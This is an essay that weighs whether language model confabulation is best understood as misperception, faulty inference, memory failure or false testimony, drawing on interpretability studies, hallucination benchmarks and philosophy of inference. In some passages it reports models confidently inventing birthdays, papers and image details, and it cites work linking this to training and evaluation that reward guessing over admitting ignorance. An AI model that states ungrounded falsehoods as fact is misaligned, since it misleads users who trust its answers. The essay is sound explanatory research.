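# Is language model confabulation a perceptual, inferential or testimonial kind of error?

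## What is a confabulation, and how do perception, inference and testimony go wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but the false parts usually read as smoothly and confidently as the rest. A confabulation is a confident false statement by a language model, whatever its cause.

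Newspapers and many technical papers call confabulation "hallucination", which in ordinary English means a failure of perception. Other writers think the error looks more like bad reasoning, a gap in memory, or an unreliable report from someone who did not know. Epistemology, the study of knowledge, separates these errors because they arise in different ways and need different corrections. Better light would help someone who misread a label, but someone who believed a liar needs a better informant. A framing, as used here, is a claim about which kind of error confabulation is.

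In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Newer chatbots make similar errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were a statistical term, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, and all were wrong.

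Several descriptions fit the birthday case, and the three dates alone can't settle which is right. The model may have registered the name as familiar when it was not, which would make the error something like a misperception. It may have moved from the request for a date to a particular date with no premise to support the step, which would be a faulty inference. It may have held some trace of the right fact and failed to recover it. The error may also be testimonial. A web page in the training text could have given a false date, though one false page would be unlikely to produce three different answers. Or the model, as a speaker, may have told its user something for which it had no grounds.

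The 2025 paper also reports an error that looks quite different. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and two rival chatbots did similarly, with answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1. The word is in the question, so the models were not missing a fact about the world. If the birthday and letter-count errors have different causes, a single framing will not cover both.

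Inconsistent definitions have made the dispute worse. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, found the word "hallucination" applied to nonsensical output, bias, plagiarism and text unfaithful to the training data. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper excludes errors learned from bad data, "lies" that earn a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. These excluded categories are nearly the same as the rival framings of confabulation, so the narrow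 definition decides part of the question in advance, while the broad one leaves it open.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

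The software then picks the next token, usually by a random draw from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The operator sets the temperature, $T$. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token; higher values make it more likely to pick one of the others.

The random draw is the most likely reason why one unchanged model gave three different birthdays. Suppose the model had no information favouring any date and spread its probability evenly across the year. Three draws would then have less than a 1% chance of including the right date. Each draw would still produce a specific day and month, so the model's ignorance would show in its probabilities but not in the text the user reads.

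Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over a very large collection of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour (DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion), so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model. The training objective rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests, answers questions and declines some of them. Declining to answer or admitting ignorance is called abstention. The model that produced the birthdays went through both stages, and Kalai and colleagues trace its guessing to pressures in each.

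The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which both add their results to the vector. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the end of the birthday question, for example, a head can bring over information from the tokens of the name. MLPs work on one position at a time and add whatever their weights associate with the vector there. Researchers link much of the recall of facts to MLPs, although attention heads also contribute.

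A fact can therefore reach an answer from two places. It may be stored knowledge, which the model can produce from its weights alone, such as the capital of France, or it may be in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the request, as the letters of DEEPSEEK were. Retrieval adds documents found by search to the prompt before the model answers, and these may contain facts that the weights lack. Kalai's birthday was not in the prompt and may never have been in the weights.

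To find out what information a model has registered, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a vector $h$ from some layer and computes, say, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1. They might fit $w$ and $b$ on the vectors for a few thousand true and false statements and then try the probe on new ones. If it sorts them well, the vectors contain information about truth, though the model may not use it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have tied to a concept, such as "this name is familiar". Researchers can get better evidence that the model uses a feature by strengthening or suppressing it and watching how the output changes. *Confabulation* (2024) mentions a definition of confabulation as a mismatch between the confidence of a model's output and what a probe reads from its internal activity. This definition assumes that the model's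 internal state and its statement disagree in every confabulation, which should be tested instead.

### Four sources of knowledge and their failures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five sources of knowledge: perception, introspection, memory, reason and testimony. Introspection, by which people know their own states of mind, is relevant to whether a model can tell that it does not know something. Confabulation could be framed as an error in any of the other four, if "reason" is taken broadly to include inference from observation.

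Perception takes in what is present. In the strict sense of "see", a person can see that there is coffee in a cup only if there is coffee in it. Misperception comes in two forms. In an illusion, an object is present but looks different from how it is. A stock example in Indian philosophy is a walker who mistakes an oyster shell for a piece of silver. In a hallucination, a person only seems to see an object, such as the cup, that isn't there.

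Inference goes from premises to a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* gives the classical case of someone who sees smoke on a hill and concludes that there is fire. For the inference to succeed, the smoke must really be on the hill, and smoke must never occur without fire. The article's example of a failed inference is "my mother must be visiting, since there is a Mazda parked outside". The observer has seen the car correctly, but many other people drive Mazdas, so the premise does not support the conclusion.

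Memory retains what a person has already learned, which need not be about the past. People can remember their current telephone number, for example. Someone who confidently gives a new acquaintance last year's number seems to remember their number but doesn't. Because memory adds nothing to what was learned, a false memory can arise either because the person recalled something badly or because they learned it wrongly and retained it perfectly.

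Testimony is knowledge gained from what someone tells you, in speech, print or any other medium. If a stranger tells you the wrong time because their watch has stopped, you can hear and understand every word and still form a false belief. Speakers can also say false things because they are lying or don't care whether what they say is true.

The Nyāya school, whose oldest surviving text dates from about 200 CE, drew up a similar list: perception, inference, analogy and testimony. Analogy was a narrow category, roughly that of recognising a water buffalo after hearing that it looks like a cow. Memory is not on the list because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011), the Indian schools judged a memory by the awareness that had formed it. They also held that a lucky true guess is not knowledge, because it did not arise in the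 right way. Similarly, if one of DeepSeek-V3's draws had landed on the correct birthday, the process behind it would have been just as bad. A false answer is only a sign that something in that process went wrong, so a framing has to describe the process itself.

Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, trained a small language model on 55 problems with solutions in Nyāya form, which give the source of the evidence before the argument begins. The model then solved all ten test problems. But these were logic puzzles that supply every fact needed, so the result has little bearing on cases where the model lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

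### The model as hearer and as speaker

To apply the concept of testimony to a language model, we have to distinguish receiving testimony from giving it. The model receives testimony during training, because most of the training text consists of people telling things to other people, and again when a user's message asserts something. When the model answers, it gives testimony to the user.

These roles can fail separately. A model that repeats a popular misconception has accurately passed on what its training text contained, and the error began with the people who wrote that text. Human hearers have some protection against this, since they can ask who is speaking and whether that person would know. Pretraining has no separate step for checking the source. Training on either a reference work or a forum joke makes the model more likely to reproduce its wording, although the model may well learn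 differences between the two kinds of text.

As for giving testimony, the Nyāya philosopher Jayanta made its truth depend on the speaker's knowledge and honesty. DeepSeek-V3 gave no sign of knowing the date. It is harder to say whether honesty even applies to it, and *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls such output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth. Either way, a user who believed the date is in the same position as the person who asked the stranger with the stopped watch. For the developer, the difference between receiving and giving false testimony matters a great deal, because correcting the training text may cure a misconception but will do nothing about a date that no text contained.

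### Do such terms apply to a machine at all?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that terms borrowed from the human mind do not help anyone understand a chatbot's factual mistakes, even if everybody takes them as metaphors. If they are right, there is little point in asking which kind of human error confabulation resembles. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory, in which a metaphor maps a familiar domain onto a less familiar one and succeeds if understanding the first helps people understand the second. A metaphor can fail because the two domains are too different, because no one can say what corresponds to what, or because the supposedly familiar domain is itself poorly understood.

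Pantsar and Fabry hold that the term "hallucination" fails on every count. Researchers do not agree on what hallucinations are even in people (the conceptual variability problem). Hallucinations are at least conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences (the systemic difference problem). Finally, people hallucinate while perceiving, whereas a chatbot's output is language production, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action (the perception-action mismatch problem).

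Pantsar and Fabry also object to "confabulation". They argue that psychiatrists and philosophers apply the word to too many conditions. Narrowing it to false memories of one's own past would exclude chatbots, which have no such past to misremember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of themselves, and nothing suggests that chatbots do. Pantsar and Fabry would rather write "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong", and they worry that some users will take the metaphors literally and credit a program with beliefs and feelings. The version published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026 draws the same conclusion about "hallucinating" and "bullshitting".

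Their detailed arguments do not address inference or received testimony. In a footnote, they suggest that the failures they describe give inductive support for abandoning the human mind as a model for chatbot errors altogether, but three failed metaphors are a rather small sample for that conclusion.

Pantsar and Fabry are probably right about experience, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. But a framing can instead be a claim about function. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system by its physics, by what its parts are designed to do, and by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Pantsar and Fabry mainly criticize the third kind of explanation, the intentional stance, while a claim about function is of the second kind. A parking sensor that reports a wall where there is none has a fault in how it takes in information, and a navigation system that sends a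 driver down a demolished road has a fault in its stored map. No one supposes that either device has experiences, but a mechanic who mixes up the two faults will replace the wrong part.

Read in this way, the framings locate the fault in different places and make different predictions.

| Framing | Where the fault would lie | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | In taking in the text of the prompt | Errors cluster on what the prompt contains; clearer input corrects them |
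| Faulty inference | In a step from available information to the answer | The model has the premises and still goes wrong; checking the steps helps |
| Failure of memory | In storing a fact or in recovering it from the weights | Errors grow more common for rarely mentioned facts; a new cue or a supplied document helps |
| False testimony received | In the training text or the user's message | The same wrong answer keeps returning, and researchers can trace it to a source |
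| False testimony given | In the step from the model's internal state to its statement | Probes find doubt, or the right answer, behind a confident falsehood; new incentives change the error rate |

Others have defended mental vocabulary on similar grounds. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, choose "confabulation" because a precise metaphor lets people reason by analogy about how a model functions. But they give no evidence from inside a model when they liken language models to the left hemisphere of the brain, which makes Pantsar and Fabry's impatience understandable. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* is more careful. It concludes that human and machine confabulation are alike mainly in observable behaviour, in that both fill gaps and seek coherence, and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence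 for a shared function. A framing should be judged by whether it predicts when models err, what probes find and which remedies work.

Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by just writing "wrong". The word applies equally to an invented birthday, a miscounted letter and a popular misconception, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about them. Yet Pantsar and Fabry want users to learn what kinds of mistakes chatbots typically make, why they make them and how to detect them. They already explain mistakes by function when they say that mistakes happen where content does not fit the model's more general patterns.

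The functional reading has two drawbacks. First, some predictions in the table overlap. For example, a document in the prompt could help by making up for a bad memory or by supplying an inference's missing premise. If two framings predict the same results in every test, the choice between them is a matter of taste. Second, one of Pantsar and Fabry's three problems still applies. A confabulation appears in a model's output, so anyone who calls it misperception has to show that the error began earlier, in what the model took in.

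## Is it misperception?

The usual objection to calling confabulation a misperception is that a text model has no senses, so it can't perceive anything wrongly. Kazei (2026) avoids the word "hallucination" for this reason in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The word's history gives the objection some support. Von Csefalvay writes in *Just noise in the neurons* that this use of the word probably goes back to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on enlarging low-resolution pictures of faces. Their program had to supply pixels that the small picture lacked, and they called this "hallucinating" faces. The word described a way of producing detail and implied nothing about perception.

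But the objection is too quick if the perceptual framing is a claim about function, since even a parking sensor can misdetect a wall. For a text model, the prompt is the stimulus. Before the model can answer a question about a person, it has to classify the name as familiar or new. On the strongest perceptual reading, confabulation is a failure of recognition, in which the model classifies a new name as familiar and answers accordingly. Researchers can test this reading. If it is right, the model should contain a recognition step that misfires when it confabulates, and correcting that step should make the model abstain instead of giving the false answer.

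### How Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a name

Researchers at Anthropic found something like this step in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research on model internals. They mainly used attribution graphs, each of which shows the features that contributed to one output token and the earlier features that raised or lowered them. They then tested the graphs by strengthening or suppressing features.

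The first example was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Without the chat formatting, the model behaved like a base model and completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. With the formatting, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but they were outweighed by a group of "can't answer" features that pushed towards the apology.

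Abstention appears to be the model's default, because features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" group. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to activate whenever a name appears, help activate it too. The model can therefore answer only if something turns abstention off. With Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

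The researchers then reversed both outcomes. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The researchers induced the Batkin confabulation, but they also studied one that arose without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for one by the less famous Josh Batson, it declined to answer. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and when the researchers switched them on, the model confabulated. For Karpathy, several of the features from the Jordan prompt were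 already active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became active enough that the model declined to answer.

So the model has a recognition step, which was active during a natural confabulation, and suppressing it made the model abstain. However, the researchers report that they had to push features well above their activity on the original prompts, and that strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. A feature pushed far outside its normal range may have effects it never has in ordinary use, so the experiments are better evidence that these features can control abstention than that they usually do.

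### Known and unknown names in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism using many more names. They studied Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models to complete statements about them, such as one naming the director of the film *12 Angry Men*. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

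They then took the model's vector at the last token of each name and broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each direction $j$ in layer $l$, they compared the fraction $f$ of known and unknown entities on which it was active:

$$s_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$$

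They ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the top one, so a direction that tracked only famous basketball players would not qualify. Reversing the subtraction gave them a direction for unknown entities, which was active on slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the directions mattered, they added a multiple of one direction to the model's vectors ($x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$) while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised abstention in the 2-billion-weight Gemma to almost 100% for all four entity types. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect, and all the effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were also large, about twice the length of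 the original vector.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same directions also controlled abstention in the chat model. Recognition therefore seems to develop in pretraining, and post-training then uses it for abstention (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026, is also about the choice between answering and abstaining). They also found that the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was known, so recognition in effect influences whether the model retrieves facts about the entity.

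### What false familiarity gets wrong

False familiarity is closer to a failure of introspection than of perception. In the Karpathy case, his name was familiar to the model, as it should have been, and the model even connected him with the right field. Its mistake was to treat the familiarity of the name as a sign that it could name one of his papers. A person makes a similar mistake when they recognise a neighbour in the street, start to introduce them to a friend and then can't produce their name. Their eyesight is fine, but they thought they knew more about the neighbour than they did.

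The method of Ferrando and colleagues can't separate familiarity from accuracy, because they defined a known entity as one about which the model gets facts right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test names included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 that Brzezinka had invented. Measurements of internal activity before the first token of the answer distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen famous name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing would score 0.5.

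Familiarity was a very poor guide to whether a model had the facts. Under a strict judge, the four models, from smallest to largest, gave consistently correct answers about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient judge, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. In many of the errors, the model identified the athlete correctly but added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

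The models also almost never abstained. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who do not exist, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer. The perceptual reading can't easily explain this, because the models' internal activity distinguished invented names from famous ones almost perfectly, yet the models still confabulated about the invented people.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports the same combination in the small Gemma. A probe separated real entities from fake ones, such as the country "Norlandia", without error from the fifth layer onwards. Yet the model fabricated answers about roughly 70% of the fake entities. Adding the direction that best separated the two groups in the model's activity made fabrication more common. The directions for detecting a fake and for producing a refusal were about 83 degrees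 apart, close to a right angle. Most likely, the model registers that the name is fake but makes little use of that information when it answers.

Kazei reached a compatible conclusion by pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal. Most of its refusals turned into confabulations, but its correct answers stayed correct, which suggests that the push affected the decision to attempt an answer and not the stored facts. All of these models are small, and post-training may connect recognition to abstention much better in larger ones, as it seems to have done in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

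If familiarity causes false answers, models should choose a wrong answer more often when it is more famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about scientists. In one configuration of Claude, the error rate was 17.40% when the wrong candidate was the more famous one and 34.19% when it was not. The other models showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the errors to more specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, which can outweigh a decisive detail in the question.

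In a true misrecognition, the model would register an unknown name as known. This happened in the Batkin experiment, but only because the researchers forced the features on. The false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai may not be an example, because Kalai is a published researcher and the model could have been right to register his name as familiar.

### Misreading a document

The term "misperception" fits more literally when the prompt contains the correct information and the model gets it wrong. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK may be an example, because a model receives a word as tokens, which can hide the individual letters. For most users, errors about a supplied document, such as a contract or a set of search results, matter more.

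Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models. A program generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew the right answer to every question. Some questions could be answered from a single document, while others were traps about people or details that the documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens and each model at its best settings, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions and the median model to about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, and one rose from 7.04% to 69.53%.

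Longer inputs cause more errors, as one would expect of a perceptual fault, since people also miss more in a crowded scene. But Roig also found that reading well and not inventing are separate abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding what was there, answering 91.47% and 90.18% of the single-document questions correctly. But they invented answers to 3.37% and 49.50%, respectively, of the trap questions, where there was nothing to find. If invention were a failure of reading, these rates should have been similar. Misreading is a better explanation for the answerable questions that each model got wrong, which were about 9% of the total.

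More recent commercial models seem to read short texts very reliably. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave the names of 995 public figures to ordinary people in short invented texts and asked three models to label each person using the text alone. When the text contradicted what the models knew about the celebrity, for example by describing someone with an actor's name as a plumber, none of the models ever gave the remembered label. Other texts mentioned only something like joining a choir, so the right label was "cannot determine". For these, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for made-up names. The differences for age and country were 14.9 and 6.8 points. The models took in what the texts stated, and the errors came from filling gaps with memory.

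Altered riddles produce errors that look more like illusions. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so there was no longer a trick. Nine models answering without extended reasoning got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred human participants showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% and 80.5% right. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar drop when 11 models were given altered logic puzzles.

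A proofreader who sees the expected word in place of the printed one makes an error of this kind. But the answers alone are not enough to tell whether a model failed to register "Monday", which would be a misperception, or registered it and looked for a trick anyway, which would be a faulty inference. Only measurements inside the model could distinguish the two.

### Objects that are not in the picture

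Models that accept images come closest to seeing. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses these and the question to write an answer. When such a model reports an object that isn't there, researchers can ask whether the encoder or the language model failed.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, studied this in LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. They took the questions LLaVA got wrong and tested the encoder alone, by comparing its vector for the picture with its vector for a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". The encoder was right on 83% of these questions, and they concluded that the fault lies mainly in the language model.

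This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also reports a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. If a "positive" is an object that is present, as is usual in such tests, these numbers imply that about four-fifths of the questions concerned objects that were in the picture but that LLaVA had missed. The encoder would have been right only about 15% of the time for the absent objects that LLaVA reported. These are the cases that resemble hallucination in people, and the encoder may well have been at fault in them.

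Their second experiment is more convincing. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers with and without the picture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it did not, so the picture had less influence on the wrong answers. In one example, a picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, and LLaVA answered "seven" whether or not it received the picture. Ren and colleagues then corrected the output with the formula

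$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\left[\,l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)\right]$$

where $l_m$ is the set of scores with the picture, $l_u$ the set without it and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 by up to 6.45 points without any change to the encoder.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro also diagnosed heart attacks and skin cancers from the nonexistent images.

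Of the errors described in the literature, a model describing an image it never received looks the most like seeing what is not there. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as inventing details within a valid situation, because here the model starts by falsely assuming that it has received an image. But the user's question suggested that assumption. Asking what fracture is visible "in this X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, so part of the error is accepting false testimony.

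In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two image models to detect answers that stayed much the same when the picture was removed. In the smaller model, a probe that compared matched pairs of answers to radiology questions was right 97.4% of the time. They suggest that some of these answers come from habits of language alone and others from false visual content that the model builds internally. The second kind would be the best example of misperception in this research, but they present it as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervention. They also found no trace of the signal in the vision encoder, so any false picture seems to form in the language model. That makes it more like imagination mistaken for sight than like a defect of the eye.

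### If perception is itself prediction

The contrast between seeing and guessing may be too sharp even for people. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference from the senses to their likely causes. Modern theories of predictive processing hold that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the senses to correct the predictions. In mathematical form, this is Bayes' rule:

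$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{cause}) \times P(\text{cause})$$

The last factor is what the perceiver expected. An illusion can occur when a strong expectation outweighs weak input, and a hallucination when there is almost no input to correct the expectation. In predictive theories, perception fails when the brain treats a signal it generated itself as evidence from outside. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) applies this idea to language models, arguing that they have nothing at their output to distinguish self-generated signals from outside evidence.

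This view does help the perceptual framing for images. With $\alpha = 1$, Ren and colleagues' correction makes each word's probability proportional to $p_m \times (p_m / p_u)$, where $p_m$ and $p_u$ are the word's probabilities with and without the picture. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p_m / p_u$ measures how well the picture fits the word, so the correction counts the picture's evidence twice and the expectation once. It treats the seventh dwarf like the same error in a person, by giving more weight to what is in view.

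The view does not help explain the birthday error. Unless the weights link Kalai's name to a date, the input factor is the same for every day of the year, so the answer depends only on the expectation, and closer attention to the prompt could not have corrected it.

This defence of the framing also has a drawback. If perceiving is a kind of inferring, then misperception is a kind of faulty inference, and the two framings no longer compete. Perceptual inferences would still differ from reasoning in that they persist even when the person knows they are wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them. A conclusion reached by reasoning usually changes when the person learns that a premise was false.

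Several of the errors that look most perceptual are not perceptual by this test. A one-sentence warning that the person in the text might only share a celebrity's name removed the errors that Wang and Song had found. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question, so the information changed how it answered. Recoverable errors also fail the test, because they disappear when someone rewords the question. Fascendini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ullman showed image models a version of the Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really did differ in length, and the models still reported an optical illusion. A person fooled by the original figure sees a difference that isn't there, whereas these models appear to have recognised a famous picture and repeated what people usually say about it.

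## Is it faulty inference?

A language model that repeats a familiar remark about a famous picture may be reasoning badly or not reasoning at all. Confabulation can be faulty inference only if language models make inferences, so classifying it that way requires an account of inference on which they do.

### Three accounts of inference

Someone who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made an inference, but someone who thinks of rain and then, out of habit, of umbrellas has not. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases.

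Paul Boghossian has the most demanding view, that people who infer must take their premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Smithies replies in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that this requirement can't plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum define inference less strictly. They count a transition between thoughts as an inference if the thoughts have a sentence-like structure and a rule built into the mind produces the transition because of that structure. One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever X, F and G stand for. The thinker needn't be conscious of the rule, and it can be fallacious. For example, a mind could have a built-in rule that goes from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained", even though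 someone may have wet the ground with a hose.

Cameron Buckner has the least demanding account of inference. A giraffe can normally kick a lion to death, but Buckner describes lions that have learned to hunt giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who sees a giraffe on sand judges that the scene resembles earlier successful hunts, and attacks. Buckner counts this judgement of similarity as an inference and treats inference in general as a refined kind of association.

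A bad inference is still an inference on all three accounts. A lioness who gets kicked in the head because the sand was slightly too shallow has still made an inference. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) use this point against Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who had argued that language models don't think because they would be irrational if they did. They reply that an irrational thinker is still a thinker, but they doubt that language models reason at all, even badly.

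### The association thesis

Their own thesis is that if language models think at all, they only associate. In an association, one thought activates another without any rule in between. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" may think of lawyers, for example, without judging that any lawyer is unscrupulous. The thesis is about these transitions between thoughts, not the hardware that implements them, since everyone agrees that a neural network consists of weighted connections.

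To test it, Gottlieb and colleagues ask what can break a transition. They borrow an example from Mandelbaum, in which someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell will keep causing nausea even if the person learns that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk is harmless, because reasons don't break an association. An association weakens through extinction, in which one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, or through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite reward or punishment. An inference should respond to reasons, so if only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition, it is probably associative.

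They then consider ways to change a language model. Suppose developers trained one only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". More pretraining on Wikipedia would gradually stop it from writing "furiously" after "sleep", which is extinction. If a model tells users that their questions are stupid, human raters can give those answers low scores until it stops, which is counterconditioning. They set aside changing the temperature because, although it also alters the output, it doesn't target any particular transition.

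Gottlieb and colleagues admit that what models do in conversation doesn't look much like associative learning. A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model will stop calling it the capital of Texas. A model shown that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7 will answer that 4 gives 9, apparently by finding the rule $y = 2x + 1$. They reply that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. Because a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, they argue, nothing a user types can become a reason on which the model acts.

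This reply is not convincing. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and a model could hold a premise in its internal activity for the length of a conversation. People often draw conclusions from things they soon forget. Moreover, once the test excludes chatting, the only direct way to change a model is to train it, and training always counts as extinction or counterconditioning. The test would then classify every transition in every such network as associative, even if the network had learned a strict logical rule.

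### Looking for steps inside the model

Evidence from inside models is a better guide. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced name recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

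This is the best-known evidence of multi-step reasoning inside a model, but a defender of the association thesis can describe it as two associations in a row. Lindsey and colleagues also found that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't tell from this example how common such steps are.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report a result that is harder for the association thesis to explain. They gave Llama3-70B groups of three random tokens that followed one of two patterns. In ABA, the last token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a new group correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, learned associations between them could not supply the answer.

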